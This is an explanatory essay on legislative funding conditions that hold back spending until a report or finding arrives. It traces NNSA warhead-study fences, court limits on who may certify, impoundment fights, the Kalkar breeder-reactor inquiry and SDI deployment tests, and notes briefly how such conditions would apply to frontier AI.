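# Making public money wait for a scientific review: funding conditions on dangerous technologies, from Cold War weapons to advanced AI

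## How a legislature makes spending wait for a report

A funding condition is a clause that bars spending appropriated money on a named activity until a stated event occurs. The event is often the arrival of a report, and sometimes a finding by a named official or body that the activity meets a stated standard. The activity itself remains legal. People in Washington call this fencing the money.

The United States Congress has used clauses that make spending wait for a report, and looser arrangements like them, on nuclear warheads, missile defences, chemical weapons plants, airline passenger screening and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. These clauses appeal to people worried about frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date) because they make a programme wait for scientific review without requiring a ban. But they are weaker there because private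 companies pay for most frontier AI. The mechanics are easier to see in nuclear weapons research, where the government pays for everything.

### Permission, money, commitment

Before an agency can spend, Congress normally passes both an authorization, which permits a programme, and a separate appropriation, which provides its money. For the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American warheads, these come in the yearly defence authorization act and the yearly energy and water appropriations act. The two amounts can differ. *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Nuclear Weapons Activities* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that Congress authorized $19.98 billion for weapons activities in fiscal 2025 but appropriated $19.293 billion. NNSA could use only the appropriated amount. The authorizing law still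 matters because it can constrain how an agency spends the money it receives (Behrens, *Appropriations for FY2005*, 2004).

In the third step, the agency obligates the money, which means it makes a legal commitment to spend it, such as by signing a contract. It pays later, as the work gets done. Most funding conditions block the obligation. The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit money that Congress has not made available, and knowingly violating it is a crime, so an official cannot legally sign a contract while a statutory condition on its funding is unmet.

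Withholding the money is usually enough to stop the work. Contractors run the warhead laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and they study warheads because the government pays them to. If NNSA cannot commit the money, the study does not happen. Congress does not have to make studying a warhead a crime or find somebody to enforce the ban. But a laboratory with another source of money could carry on with the study.

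Late budgets add to the delay. The fiscal year begins on October 1, but Congress did not approve the final energy and water bill for fiscal 2004 until November 18, 2003, and the President signed it on December 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's chronology. Any waiting period in the act therefore could not start until two months into the fiscal year.

### The parts of a condition

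Section 313 of that act, U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 137*, is a short example. It concerns the Advanced Concepts Initiative, a small NNSA programme of studies on possible new warheads. The section bars spending any money in the act's Energy Department title under the heading for atomic energy defence on "additional and exploratory studies" under the initiative. The bar lasts until 30 days after the NNSA Administrator submits to Congress a detailed report on the studies planned for the year.

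Section 313 lacks most of the remaining parts. It names no outside reviewer, so NNSA, the agency that wants the money, writes the report. The report must be detailed and unclassified, apart from an optional annex, but the section sets no standard for the studies themselves. It also gives nobody a waiver, meaning a power to release the money without meeting the condition, so the money stays frozen if NNSA sends nothing.

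Drafters can set each part differently, as other clauses in the same act show. Section 313 applied only to money in its own title. Section 306, on the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal electricity seller, covered money in "this or any other Act", which left fewer other funds to draw on. Section 301 barred payments on five old laboratory contracts, including those for Los Alamos and Livermore, unless the Energy Secretary gave notice within 60 days that the department would open them to competition or let them lapse. But it allowed the laboratories to keep operating during those 60 days and exempted extensions of up to two years. Congress evidently did not want to shut a weapons laboratory by accident. A drafter who leaves out such an exception has to be ready for a shutdown or expect the agency to ask for relief.

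Under section 313, the money stays frozen if nobody acts, whereas the act's clause on restoring the Florida Everglades lets spending continue by default. *Making Appropriations for Energy and Water Development* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2003) stops the Everglades money only if four things all happen: the Secretary of the Army finds within 30 days that water entering two protected areas fails the requirements of a court decree, Florida fails to produce a satisfactory plan within 45 days, the Secretary reports that failure, and one of the two appropriations committees objects in writing. Although both clauses link money to a report, an official who prefers to keep spending under the Everglades clause can do so by not writing one.

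Finally, the effect of a late report depends on how long the appropriated money remains available. The act provides $6,272,511,000 for weapons activities and lets NNSA keep the money until it is spent, so a late report delays the programme but does not reduce its funding. If an account's money expires at the end of the year, the same delay could end a programme.

### What the money waits for

A delivery condition is a funding condition that is met when someone hands over a report, whatever the report says. Under Section 313, which is a delivery condition, NNSA could have begun its studies 30 days after describing them in a report, however alarming they were.

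A finding condition is met only when a named person or body finds that a stated standard is satisfied. Section 306 contains a modest example. Bonneville may not agree to sell energy efficiency services in the United States outside its territory unless its Administrator certifies in advance that private businesses do not offer them. A certification is a formal statement by an official, often the President or a department head, that a standard has been met. Here the official who certifies is also the one who wants to make the deal. This is common, and it means a finding condition may be less strict than it looks. Some clauses fall between the two forms. Section 201 forbids spending to settle where a California irrigation drain will empty until the Interior Secretary and the state develop a plan that conforms to the state's water quality standards. It sets a standard but names nobody to decide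 whether the plan meets it.

A parallel review is a study that the legislature orders alongside a programme without holding back the programme's money until the study is finished. Something close to this appears in the Army's part of the act, which funds an environmental study of introducing non-native oysters into Chesapeake Bay. The Secretary must consider a National Academy of Sciences report in preparing the study, but none of the money depends on what the Academy found. A parallel review may still persuade legislators to cut a programme, but the cut requires a new decision, which they could have made without the review.

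A spending condition is law only if Congress writes it into the statute. Agencies usually also follow committee direction, an instruction in a committee's report, because the same committee will write next year's bill, but they do not always follow it to the committee's satisfaction. The Congressional Research Service found no statutory rule on how the Army Corps of Engineers moves construction money between projects, only guidance in committee reports, and the conferees of 2003 listed numerous complaints about the Corps' practice.

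### Four million dollars for a stockpile plan

Section 313 was one of two restrictions on Advanced Concepts funding that year. The other, which is better known, withheld $4 million of the programme's $6 million until a report was delivered, and it shows what such a condition can and cannot do.

The George W. Bush administration had requested the $6 million to give each of the three weapons laboratories $2 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*, updated in March 2004, describes the planned work, none of which involved building a weapon. Los Alamos would improve its computer modelling and do mechanical tests. Sandia would study how commanders could track a warhead's location at all times. Livermore would study "design to effect", which means shaping a warhead to produce a chosen output of radiation or blast. About $200,000 would go to an Air Force study of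 updating an existing warhead.

The Senate voted the full amount, and the House voted nothing. The House Appropriations Committee objected partly to new weapons, but also because the Defense Department set requirements that the Energy Department had to fund and because, in the committee's view, nobody had worked out what stockpile the President's announced reductions called for. House appropriators had first asked in September 2002 for a plan reflecting those reductions, according to Arms Control Association's *House Slashes Nuclear Weapons Budget Request*, and their subcommittee chairman, the Ohio Republican David Hobson, complained the following year that they were "still waiting".

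The compromise adopted the Senate's figure and required an answer to the House's question. The American Institute of Physics' *Final Funding Legislation on Administration's Nuclear Weapons Initiatives* (2003) reproduces the wording, which made $4 million available "only after the official delivery" of a revised stockpile plan and a 90-day review by the appropriations and armed services committees. The plan was to show, by weapon system and warhead type, how the two departments would carry out the President's reductions. This condition appears in the conference report, in which House and Senate negotiators explain their agreement, but not in the statute's weapons paragraph. The $4 million limit was therefore committee direction, while section 313, which covered the same programme, was law.

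Both conditions held, at least for a while. NNSA sent the section 313 report on March 3, 2004, so the studies stayed suspended until April 2, halfway through the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The stockpile plan had been due in early February. Yourish and Johnson's *Proposed Energy Department Budget Would Boost Funds for Nuclear Weapons* reports that at a hearing on February 12, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld promised the plan for later that spring. "You'll get your money then," replied Hobson, one of the programme's chief opponents. He did not mention whether the plan's quality would matter.

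The classified plan arrived at the start of June. Its unclassified cover letter, printed in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Administration Plans Significant Reduction In Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2004), presents the plan "as requested in the conference report" and also defends the advanced concepts programme. Ninety days from June 3 is September 1, so the $4 million would have become available with a month of the fiscal year left.

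The clause seems to have worked as a way of obtaining a document. *What's Behind Bush's Nuclear Cuts?* (Norris and Kristensen, 2004) credits Congress with pushing the administration into the decision behind the plan, which was to cut the stockpile by about half. It is hard to say how much of the push came from the $4 million. The sum was trivial beside a $6.27 billion account, and the Arms Control Association's *Bush Plans to Cut Atomic Arsenal* describes both a long internal debate and two years of outside pressure. A fence that small is unlikely to have determined the size of the American arsenal, though it may well have determined when Congress heard about the cut.

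The clause was a weak control on new warheads. It left $2 million unrestricted and did not cover the separate $7.5 million for the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a proposed bomb for buried targets. The required report covered how many warheads the country would keep, and did not have to address whether new designs were useful, safe or likely to require nuclear testing. The departments that wanted the money wrote the report. The 90-day wait gave four committees time to read it but no power to block the spending. A committee that disliked the plan would have had to persuade Congress to pass new legislation.

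On June 9, about a week after the plan arrived, Hobson's subcommittee removed all Advanced Concepts money from the following year's bill, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *House Subcommittee Zeroes Funds for New Nuclear Weapons* (2004). The Arms Control Association's *Congress Axes Funding for New Nukes* reports that the final bill, in November, redirected the requested $9 million to making existing warheads more reliable. The programme lost its money in an ordinary appropriations fight, even though it had met its condition.

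A finding condition on the same money might have read like this:

> NNSA may not obligate $4 million of the $6 million provided for Advanced Concepts until (1) JASON has reported to the Secretary of Energy on whether warheads in the revised stockpile plan can meet the military needs that the studies address; (2) the Secretary finds that they cannot; and (3) 90 days have passed since the Secretary sent the finding and the JASON report to Congress.

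Delivering the report is no longer enough to release the money. If the existing warheads are adequate, the Secretary cannot honestly make the finding, and the money remains withheld. If the Secretary makes the finding against the scientists' advice, Congress has both the finding and the report, and three months to act. The weak point is now the Secretary, who wants the programme and can interpret "military needs" broadly. Congress could try giving the decision to the scientists, though the courts limit which decisions it may hand to people outside the executive branch.

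The stricter clause can also block the only research that would show whether its standard is met. These were early studies, meant partly to find out whether new designs offered anything. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents of an earlier ban on research into low-yield warheads had similarly argued that the ban prevented anyone from assessing what such weapons might be worth. Congress repealed that ban in the same budget cycle. The Energy Secretary could then pursue research on a low-yield weapon but could not begin engineering development without specific authorization. For a technology whose risks come mainly from building or using it, a finding condition is probably also better placed just before engineering development.

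### Who the reviewers are

Neither Advanced Concepts condition involved an independent reviewer, meaning a body outside the programme's chain of command. Four such reviewers appear repeatedly in American disputes over dangerous technology, and they differ a good deal in who controls them.

Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 as a private body that advises the government on request. It and its sister academies of engineering and medicine form the National Academies. For most of the twentieth century, an arm called the National Research Council ran their studies. The Academies appoint a committee of unpaid experts for each study. The sponsor pays for the study, and is often the agency whose programme is under review. Outside referees read the draft, and the public can read most final reports, though classified work goes to the sponsor and others with clearance.

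JASON is a group of several dozen scientists, mostly university professors with security clearances, who have advised the government since 1960 and do much of their work in the summer. Current members choose new ones. Agencies commission studies and pay for them through a contractor, and each report goes to the agency that requested it. Many reports are classified, and outsiders might not learn that a study exists.

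The Government Accountability Office (GAO), called the General Accounting Office until July 2004, is an arm of Congress with a permanent staff of auditors and analysts. A congressional commission recommends candidates for its head, the Comptroller General, and the President appoints one of them, with the Senate's consent, to a single fifteen-year term. Congress funds GAO directly, so the agencies it audits do not pay for its work. GAO does work that a statute requires or a committee requests, and publishes most of the results.

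The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also belonged to Congress, which created it in 1972 and funded it until 1995. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, appointed its director and approved its studies. Congressional committees requested the studies, and OTA staff wrote them with help from outside panels. Most of the reports were public.

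## What the courts and budget law allow

Congress can make money wait for almost any event it can describe, but it has less freedom in choosing who decides whether the event has happened. Consider three wordings for a clause on a hazardous programme. The money stays frozen:

- until the National Academies delivers a report on the programme's safety;
- until the Secretary in charge, having received that report, certifies that the programme is safe;
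- until the National Academies certifies that the programme is safe.

A clause that withholds money only until the report is delivered or the Secretary issues a certification is almost certainly lawful. A clause that gives the Academies the final decision is probably unlawful. These conclusions require some inference, because the Supreme Court cases they rest on concerned tariffs, coal, deportation, the deficit and telephone charges, not funding conditions.

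### Findings that switch a law on

The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. It also told the President to suspend that treatment for any producing country whose duties on American goods he deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Importers argued that this gave him the power to make law, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Court reasoned that Congress had already set the duties and the circumstances in which they would apply, and that the President was the "mere agent of the law-making department" in finding whether those circumstances existed.

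The opinion lists a century of similar laws. One looks a lot like a modern safety condition, because it stopped an activity by default and let it resume after an official made a finding about a biological risk. In 1866 Congress banned imports of cattle and hides, but the ban would no longer apply to a country once the Treasury Secretary officially determined that its animals would not tend to spread disease among American herds.

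Two justices rejected this part of the reasoning. They accepted laws that depended on a defined event, such as France revoking a decree, but thought the words "may deem" left the President to make a policy judgement. The word "safe" also leaves room for a policy judgement, so a careful drafter would say what the programme must be safe against and to what degree.

*J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928) concerned a law that also required a review. The Tariff Act of 1922 let the President change a duty by up to half to equalize production costs at home and abroad, but only after the Tariff Commission, a government body, had investigated and heard the interested parties. The commission did not set the duty itself. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer challenged the increase. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it because Congress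 had laid down "an intelligible principle" for the President to follow. The clause in which a Secretary certifies after receiving a report has the same structure, with the Academies in place of the commission and the release of money in place of the change in duty.

A delivery condition needs less support from these cases, since no one has to exercise judgement to see that a report has arrived. In practice, though, a reviewer that never finishes can hold up the money indefinitely, which gives it a veto Congress may not have intended. Drafters can prevent this by releasing the money on a fixed date if the report is late, but an agency that controls the reviewer's access to information then has a reason to provide it slowly.

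### Private reviewers

Because the National Academies is a private body, letting its certificate control the funding would be legally risky. In the leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a 1935 law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal, together with more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that Congress had given this power to private persons whose interests often conflicted with those of the people they would regulate, rather than to a "presumptively disinterested" official body.

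The government had argued that the law fit the *Field* line of cases because the agreement among producers and miners was an event that brought the rules into force. Chief Justice Hughes answered in a separate opinion that this reasoning would let Congress hand lawmaking to anyone, simply by calling their orders "events". Someone defending an Academies veto would have to make much the same argument as the government.

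The comparison is not exact, because the Academies does not compete with the weapons laboratories, and holding back an agency's money is different from imposing working hours on an unwilling mine owner. A veto held by a panel of engineers from rival AI companies would come much closer to what the Court condemned. Even an Academies veto raises a separate difficulty, because the Constitution prescribes how the government appoints people who exercise significant federal authority, and Academies committee members are not appointed that way.

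Private parties may, however, advise a government body that holds the power itself. After *Carter Coal*, Congress gave the price-setting power to a commission and let coal producers assist it. The Court accepted this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* and followed the same approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), according to Oyez, a database of Supreme Court cases.

That case concerned the charges that telephone companies pay to subsidize service for rural areas, schools and others. A private non-profit company projects the programme's costs each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the projections to set the charge. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) explains that the commission may change the projections, but they count as approved if it does nothing for 14 days. A lower court thought this gave the company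 the real decision. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three because the commission had kept all the decision-making power. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* says the commission used the company "only for non-binding advice".

Congress could use the 14-day rule as a model for a clause stronger than ordinary consultation. The Academies' finding would take effect after two weeks unless the Secretary rejected it in writing and gave reasons. The Secretary would keep the legal decision but would have to overrule the scientists openly. The clause would probably survive a court challenge, though no Secretary has the control over the Academies that the commission had over the non-profit company. The company was doing accounting under the commission's rules, and according to Oyez the commission appointed its board and approved its budget.

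### Committees and GAO

Congress cannot reserve the decision for one chamber or a committee either. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber reverse the Attorney General's decision on whether to deport somebody. Congress had delegated that decision and could take it back only by passing another law through both chambers and presenting it to the President. If one chamber cannot reverse a delegated decision alone, neither can a committee. A clause that releases money "upon approval by the Committees on Appropriations" is therefore invalid, and the committee objection in the 2003 Everglades clause was doubtful for the same reason.

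*Chadha* did not disturb clauses that require a report and then a wait, as the condition on the 2004 stockpile plan did.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) applied similar reasoning to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. A 1985 deficit law had him review two budget offices' deficit estimates and specify, programme by programme, the cuts needed to meet a target. The President then had to order those cuts "without the slightest variation". Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution for causes as broad as "inefficiency", and the Court held that an officer whom Congress can dismiss may not execute the laws, even if dismissal is unlikely. To prepare his reports on the deficit, he had to interpret the statute and judge facts under it, which the Court regarded as the essence of executing a law.

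A clause that releases money when GAO delivers an audit should survive this ruling, as should one that requires a Secretary to consider the audit before certifying. A clause that releases money only if GAO finds the programme satisfactory probably fails, because GAO would again be applying a legal standard and binding the executive with the result. GAO is the reviewer least able to hold a veto over the agencies because it is the most independent of them.

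Congress still writes conditions that require an official to certify something after consultation. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 bars the Secretary of Defense from changing the overhead rates paid on university research grants until he certifies that the department has developed an alternative in consultation with researchers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026). This condition delays the rate change but does not withhold grant money.

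### Signing statements

Presidents often object to parts of a bill when they sign it, using a signing statement to explain how the executive branch will interpret the law. The statement does not change the law, but Congress can learn from it which clauses officials may not treat as binding. President Reagan used one to object to the Comptroller General's power over the President in the 1985 deficit law, and the U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about seven months later.

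Since *Chadha*, presidents have routinely announced that they will treat a requirement for committee approval as a requirement to notify the committee. They have treated GAO vetoes similarly. The homeland security appropriations act for fiscal 2004 made an airline screening system, the predecessor of Secure Flight, wait until GAO reported that the system met stated conditions. When President George W. Bush signed the act, he declared that clause merely advisory. Presidents object less to plain reporting requirements, except where they see an intrusion on military command or diplomacy.

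Agencies do not always use the freedom these statements claim for them. In 1984 Reagan objected to clauses in an appropriations act covering NASA that required committee approval. The House Appropriations Committee then proposed removing both its veto and NASA's permission to exceed certain spending ceilings. NASA's administrator offered to seek the committees' approval informally, because he needed the flexibility more than a win on the constitutional question. An agency that expects to ask Congress for money every year may still follow a clause that is void in court.

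### When the executive would rather not spend

NNSA wrote its 2004 report because it wanted to begin its warhead studies. But an administration that dislikes a programme can choose not to write such a report, and then lawfully withhold money that Congress meant it to spend because the funding condition has not been met.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits withholding more generally. Congress passed it after President Nixon refused to spend large sums it had appropriated. A president may propose a rescission (a permanent cancellation) and hold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the proposal. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money. The act also permits temporary delays, but only to provide for contingencies, to achieve savings, or where a law specifically provides for the delay. A funding condition is such a law, but the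 act does not let a president delay money because of disagreement with the programme.

In July 2025 Congress approved, by simple majorities, the second Trump administration's request to cancel about $9 billion in funding, mostly for foreign aid. Ordinary appropriations usually need some votes from the minority party in the Senate. If that party trades its votes for a fenced programme, the majority can later cancel the programme's funding without its support.

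At the end of August the President proposed cancelling a further $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so late that the 45 days would run past the end of the fiscal year. A district judge ordered the administration to spend the money that was about to expire. On September 26, four days before the fiscal year ended, the Supreme Court suspended the order for about $4 billion. It found, at that early stage, that the Impoundment Control Act probably barred the aid groups' suit.

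Congress responded partly by adding instructions to the appropriations package that the President signed on January 23, 2026. The package came with hundreds of provisions on how agencies should spend their science money, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as an answer to the withholding. Such instructions may not be enough. According to Legis1, a political news service, GAO found in August 2026 that the Commerce Department had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion appropriated for advanced microelectronics research, despite a law that required it to run the programmes. The department cited the administration's current priorities, and GAO recommended that it produce plans to comply.

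The executive branch also sets funding conditions. Before an agency can use an appropriation, the President's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) apportions it, releasing the money in portions and sometimes attaching conditions in footnotes. The Agricultural Research Service's *FY26 BF Spend Plan* contains such a footnote on $3,554,809 carried over for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, an animal-disease laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas. The money becomes available ten business days after the Agriculture Department gives OMB an "agreed-upon spend plan" showing how it will serve "Administration priorities". Until then, the department may use the money only for payroll and legally required payments.

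Like section 313 of the 2003 act, the footnote requires a document and then a wait, but it is stricter because OMB must approve the plan. Under *Chadha*, congressional committees cannot have that power of approval. The release depended on the administration's priorities, not on risk. The money was for repairs that the laboratory needed to obtain and keep its biosafety certification. Because the money does not expire, a delay would only postpone the repairs.

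### Who can enforce a condition

Under the Antideficiency Act, officials who knowingly and wilfully overspend face up to two years in prison, but prosecutors appear never to have brought a case. In practice, officials comply because agencies can discipline them, because agencies must report violations to Congress, and because career officials are reluctant to sign for money they may not have. The act also forbids spending more than OMB has apportioned, so these officials have reason to respect OMB's limits as well as those of Congress.

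In 2014 the Obama administration went ahead with a prisoner exchange without meeting a funding condition. The defence appropriations act barred spending to transfer detainees from Guantánamo Bay unless the administration had notified Congress 30 days ahead, which is about as simple as a delivery condition can be. President Obama had warned in a signing statement on the related authorization act that its transfer limits could be unconstitutional in some circumstances. On May 31 the administration sent five Taliban detainees to Qatar in return for an American soldier, without giving the 30 days' notice. GAO concluded in August that the Defense Department had broken the condition, and that it had also violated the Antideficiency Act because it had no lawful money for the transfer. The department disagreed and faced no further legal consequences.

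Congress takes GAO's opinions seriously, but executive agencies do not accept them as binding, and after *Bowsher* it is hard to see how Congress could make them so. They can also come late. In January 2020 GAO found that OMB had unlawfully used apportionment footnotes to withhold military aid from Ukraine, four months after the White House had released the money. The Impoundment Control Act allows the Comptroller General to sue for the release of withheld funds, but in the act's first fifty years GAO did so only once, in 1975, and the case ended without a ruling on the merits.

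Anyone else who sues must first show a personal injury. In *Bowsher* the U.S. Supreme Court could hear the case because the deficit law had denied members of a federal employees' union a scheduled increase in benefits. The Court did not decide whether members of Congress could have sued without the union. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) it held that individual members generally cannot sue over a loss of legislative power. A research group whose grant has stopped can point to the lost money, but someone who fears a programme that began before its safety review was finished will usually struggle to show an injury until something goes wrong.

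Even a plaintiff harmed by the spending may have no right to sue under the spending law. In 2019 the Trump administration moved $2.5 billion of Pentagon money to a border wall under a statute that allowed such transfers only for unforeseen military requirements, and never for something Congress had refused to fund. Environmental groups won an injunction, but the Supreme Court let the spending proceed while the case continued, because the groups probably had no right to enforce those limits. If the same reasoning applied to a funding condition on a dangerous technology, the agency could spend the money before any court decided whether the review met the statute's requirements.

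## A German reactor and American missile defence, 1978–1990

Even when everyone obeys a condition, somebody has to judge whether the technology meets the standard, which is hardest when the system has never run. In 1978 West Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, put off deciding whether a new kind of reactor could operate until a commission had advised on it. In 1985 Congress barred deployment of a missile defence system until the President certified that it passed two tests. These conditions applied to operating the reactor and deploying the defences. They were not funding conditions in the strict sense, because money for construction and research continued during the reviews.

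### The Bundestag's reservation

The SNR-300 was a 300-megawatt prototype power station at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. It was a fast breeder, a reactor that runs on plutonium and can turn common uranium into more plutonium. Liquid sodium would cool it. Construction began in 1973, with Belgium and the Netherlands each taking a 15 per cent share. By 1978, some members of the Bundestag feared that the prototype would commit West Germany to breeders permanently.

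On 14 December 1978, the Bundestag resolved to let construction and research continue. It said that it "expects" to decide again, after a fundamental political debate, before the reactor starts up, and it promised an inquiry commission to prepare that decision. The full wording is in the Bundestag commission's report on Kalkar, *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982).

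The resolution had little legal force because it was not a statute, and four months earlier the Federal Constitutional Court had held that the existing Atomic Energy Act was a sufficient basis for licensing a breeder. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia issued the licences. The reservation was a political promise that nobody would start the reactor without asking parliament again, and the government kept funding the reactor in the meantime.

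In 1980 a first commission proposed that the breeder should be no less safe than a modern pressurized-water reactor, the usual kind in West German power stations. To test this, the commission asked for a risk study involving scientists with opposing views on breeders. Members of the Bundestag tabled questions suggesting that so large a study would delay the reactor and endanger its foreign partnership.

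### Two estimates of the same accident

The research ministry gave the study to the Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), a reactor safety organisation led by Adolf Birkhofer. A subcontract went to the physicist Jochen Benecke, who formed a group of sceptics called the Forschungsgruppe Schneller Brüter (FGSB). Birkhofer was supposed to combine their work in a joint report, but the teams never produced one. GRS delivered its analysis in April 1982. FGSB delivered its second volume on 13 September, ten days before the commission's deadline. The Bundestag had already extended that deadline for FGSB's sake.

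Both teams concentrated on a Bethe-Tait accident. Boiling sodium would speed up the chain reaction in the SNR-300, whereas the chain reaction in an ordinary reactor dies down when it loses its cooling water. If the coolant pumps stopped and both emergency shutdown systems failed, the sodium would start to boil within seconds and the fuel would melt. Molten fuel that clumped together could then cause a power surge violent enough to hurl sodium against the reactor's lid. The designers had planned for 370 megajoules of mechanical energy, roughly the energy of 90 kilograms of TNT.

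GRS tried to calculate how likely this was. It put the chance that one shutdown system would fail at one in 10,000 a year. If the two systems failed independently, the chance of losing both would be one in 100 million. But they shared a tank, the sodium and the structure of the core, so a single fault might disable both, and the chance could be as high as one in 10,000. GRS chose one in a million, the geometric midpoint between the two. As far as GRS knew, the true figure could have been a hundred times higher or lower.

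For the next step GRS surveyed breeder specialists in several countries. They estimated a 68 per cent chance that the reactor tank would survive the destruction of the core, and a 0.3 per cent chance that the lid would fail and throw large amounts of fuel and sodium into the outer building.

FGSB estimated how bad an accident could be but gave no frequencies for the damage. It used the computer program SIMMER II to study molten fuel falling back together and restarting the chain reaction, and concluded that this would happen often and release well over 370 megajoules. It calculated the consequences by assuming that half the core would vaporize into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Neither team calculated the whole accident from beginning to end.

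The commission compared their worst cases with the worst case in an earlier German study of pressurized-water reactors:

| | SNR-300, GRS | SNR-300, FGSB | Pressurized-water reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | None | Up to 1,400 | 14,500 |
| Later deaths, mainly from cancer | Up to 35,000 | Up to 2.7 million | 100,000 |
| Share of plutonium and similar elements released | 5% | 38% | 0.3% |

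The gap between 35,000 and 2.7 million came partly from the amount of plutonium released and partly from biology. Commission members who rejected FGSB's work said that FGSB had used ten times the accepted figure for how much plutonium the gut absorbs and five times the accepted figure for the harm done by alpha radiation, and had confused the radius of particles with their diameter. GRS and the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre reported that, with better supported data, FGSB's model gave results close to GRS's. But GRS was the rival team, and Karlsruhe had developed the breeder.

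GRS's analysis had its own weak point, the assumption that the outer containment would hold for five minutes, long enough for much of the radioactive material to settle inside. GRS had found that the containment as designed would leak badly at an overpressure of 0.6 bar, so it calculated the worst case for a version strengthened to 0.9 bar. Its results therefore described a better reactor than the one then going through licensing. The commission's minority said that without the improvement, the containment would fail within seconds and the harm would be several times greater.

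### Eleven votes to five

The commission had seven members of parliament and nine experts, whom the parties had nominated partly for their differing views. Eleven members signed statements supporting operation and five signed a recommendation against it. All four parliamentarians from the conservative CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP were in favour, while two of the three Social Democrats, including the chairman, were against. Two of the experts who voted with the majority were not independent. Birkhofer was helping to judge his own study, and Walter Stoll was the managing director of a company that made plutonium fuel.

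The two sides disagreed about what a comparison of risk should measure. Suppose an accident at one reactor kills 100 people once in 10,000 years, and an accident at another kills a million people once in 100 million years. Both average one death per century. Nine of the eleven members in the majority conceded that such averages alone were a problematic guide to very rare but very damaging accidents. But they insisted on judging damage together with its likelihood, because nobody can state an upper limit on the harm a technology could do. On that basis the majority found the two types of reactor being compared about equally risky. The minority replied that nobody really knew the chance of a serious accident at Kalkar, so the possible damage had to count separately. The first commission had asked that both the average risk of an energy system and the worst damage it could do be acceptable.

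The minority also objected to the survey of specialists because barely a dozen people in the world could answer its central question, and all of them had helped to develop breeders. The minority thought nobody should trust a new technology until independent critics could check the developers' claims.

The majority's criticism of the figure of 2.7 million deaths was persuasive, but it did not show that GRS's figures were right. GRS's most important probability was an educated guess, and its estimate of the frequency of the accident it studied most closely was based partly on experience at Phénix, a French breeder reactor. Two members of the majority, a Social Democrat and a trade unionist, acknowledged that their support involved subjective judgement and a willingness to take risks.

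The commission finished on 24 September 1982. A week later the FDP changed sides and the Bundestag replaced the Social Democratic chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, with Helmut Kohl of the CDU. The new majority lifted the reservation in December. The commission's report made this easier to defend, but the CDU/CSU already wanted the reactor to run, and its members had pressed for an earlier deadline. If five votes on the commission had gone the other way, Kohl's government would probably still have had enough votes in parliament to lift the reservation. An early election then cut the commission's work short. The Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung und Technologie* notes that the commission could make a recommendation only on Kalkar in the short parliamentary term, so the promised advice on breeders in general never came.

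### Why the reactor never ran

The reservation did not delay the start of operation, because the builders did not expect to finish before the end of 1985. By then the Social Democratic government of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against the reactor, and it withheld the final licence. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 hardened the opposition. In 1990 the Constitutional Court confirmed that the federal government could give the state binding instructions on the licence, but the reactor still did not have it when the research minister announced the end of the project in March 1991.

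The reactor had cost about seven billion marks, several times the original estimate. The commission's majority had refused to consider the "worrying" rise in costs because its mandate covered only safety. The minority had cited both cost and the falling need for the reactor among its reasons for opposition. By 1991 uranium was cheap, and neither the federal government nor the companies involved wanted to keep paying for an idle plant. Cost was not part of the condition, but it helped end the project once the state had blocked operation.

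The inquiry's most useful result may have been GRS's discovery that the containment was weak, which GRS made because it had to work through an accident in detail. The Bundestag had let the builders spend for four years before it decided the main question, which made refusal more expensive. A reservation on the next stage of construction money would have forced the decision sooner, though with even less evidence about how the reactor would behave.

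### The price of one more missile

President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983. It was a research programme on ways to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, partly from space. Congress attached its condition in section 222 of Public Law 99-145, the defence authorization act of November 1985. No system that came out of the programme could be deployed, even in part, unless the President certified to Congress in writing that it was:

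- survivable, meaning that it could stay effective enough to fulfil its mission under determined attack;
- "cost effective at the margin", meaning that it could stay effective for less than it would cost an enemy to develop countermeasures and build enough missiles to overcome it.

Even after the certification, Congress had to pass a new law authorizing the deployment money. The research money, $2.75 billion that year, had no such conditions. Congress had taken both tests from a February speech by Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser.

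Under the second test, adding to the defence must cost less than adding the missiles it would have to destroy. In an invented example, a new Soviet missile costs $40 million, and the United States needs two interceptors within range to destroy it. The interceptors orbit the Earth, so only one in ten is within range at any moment, and the United States has to add 20. At $1.5 million each, they cost $30 million, which is $10 million less than the missile, so the defence passes.

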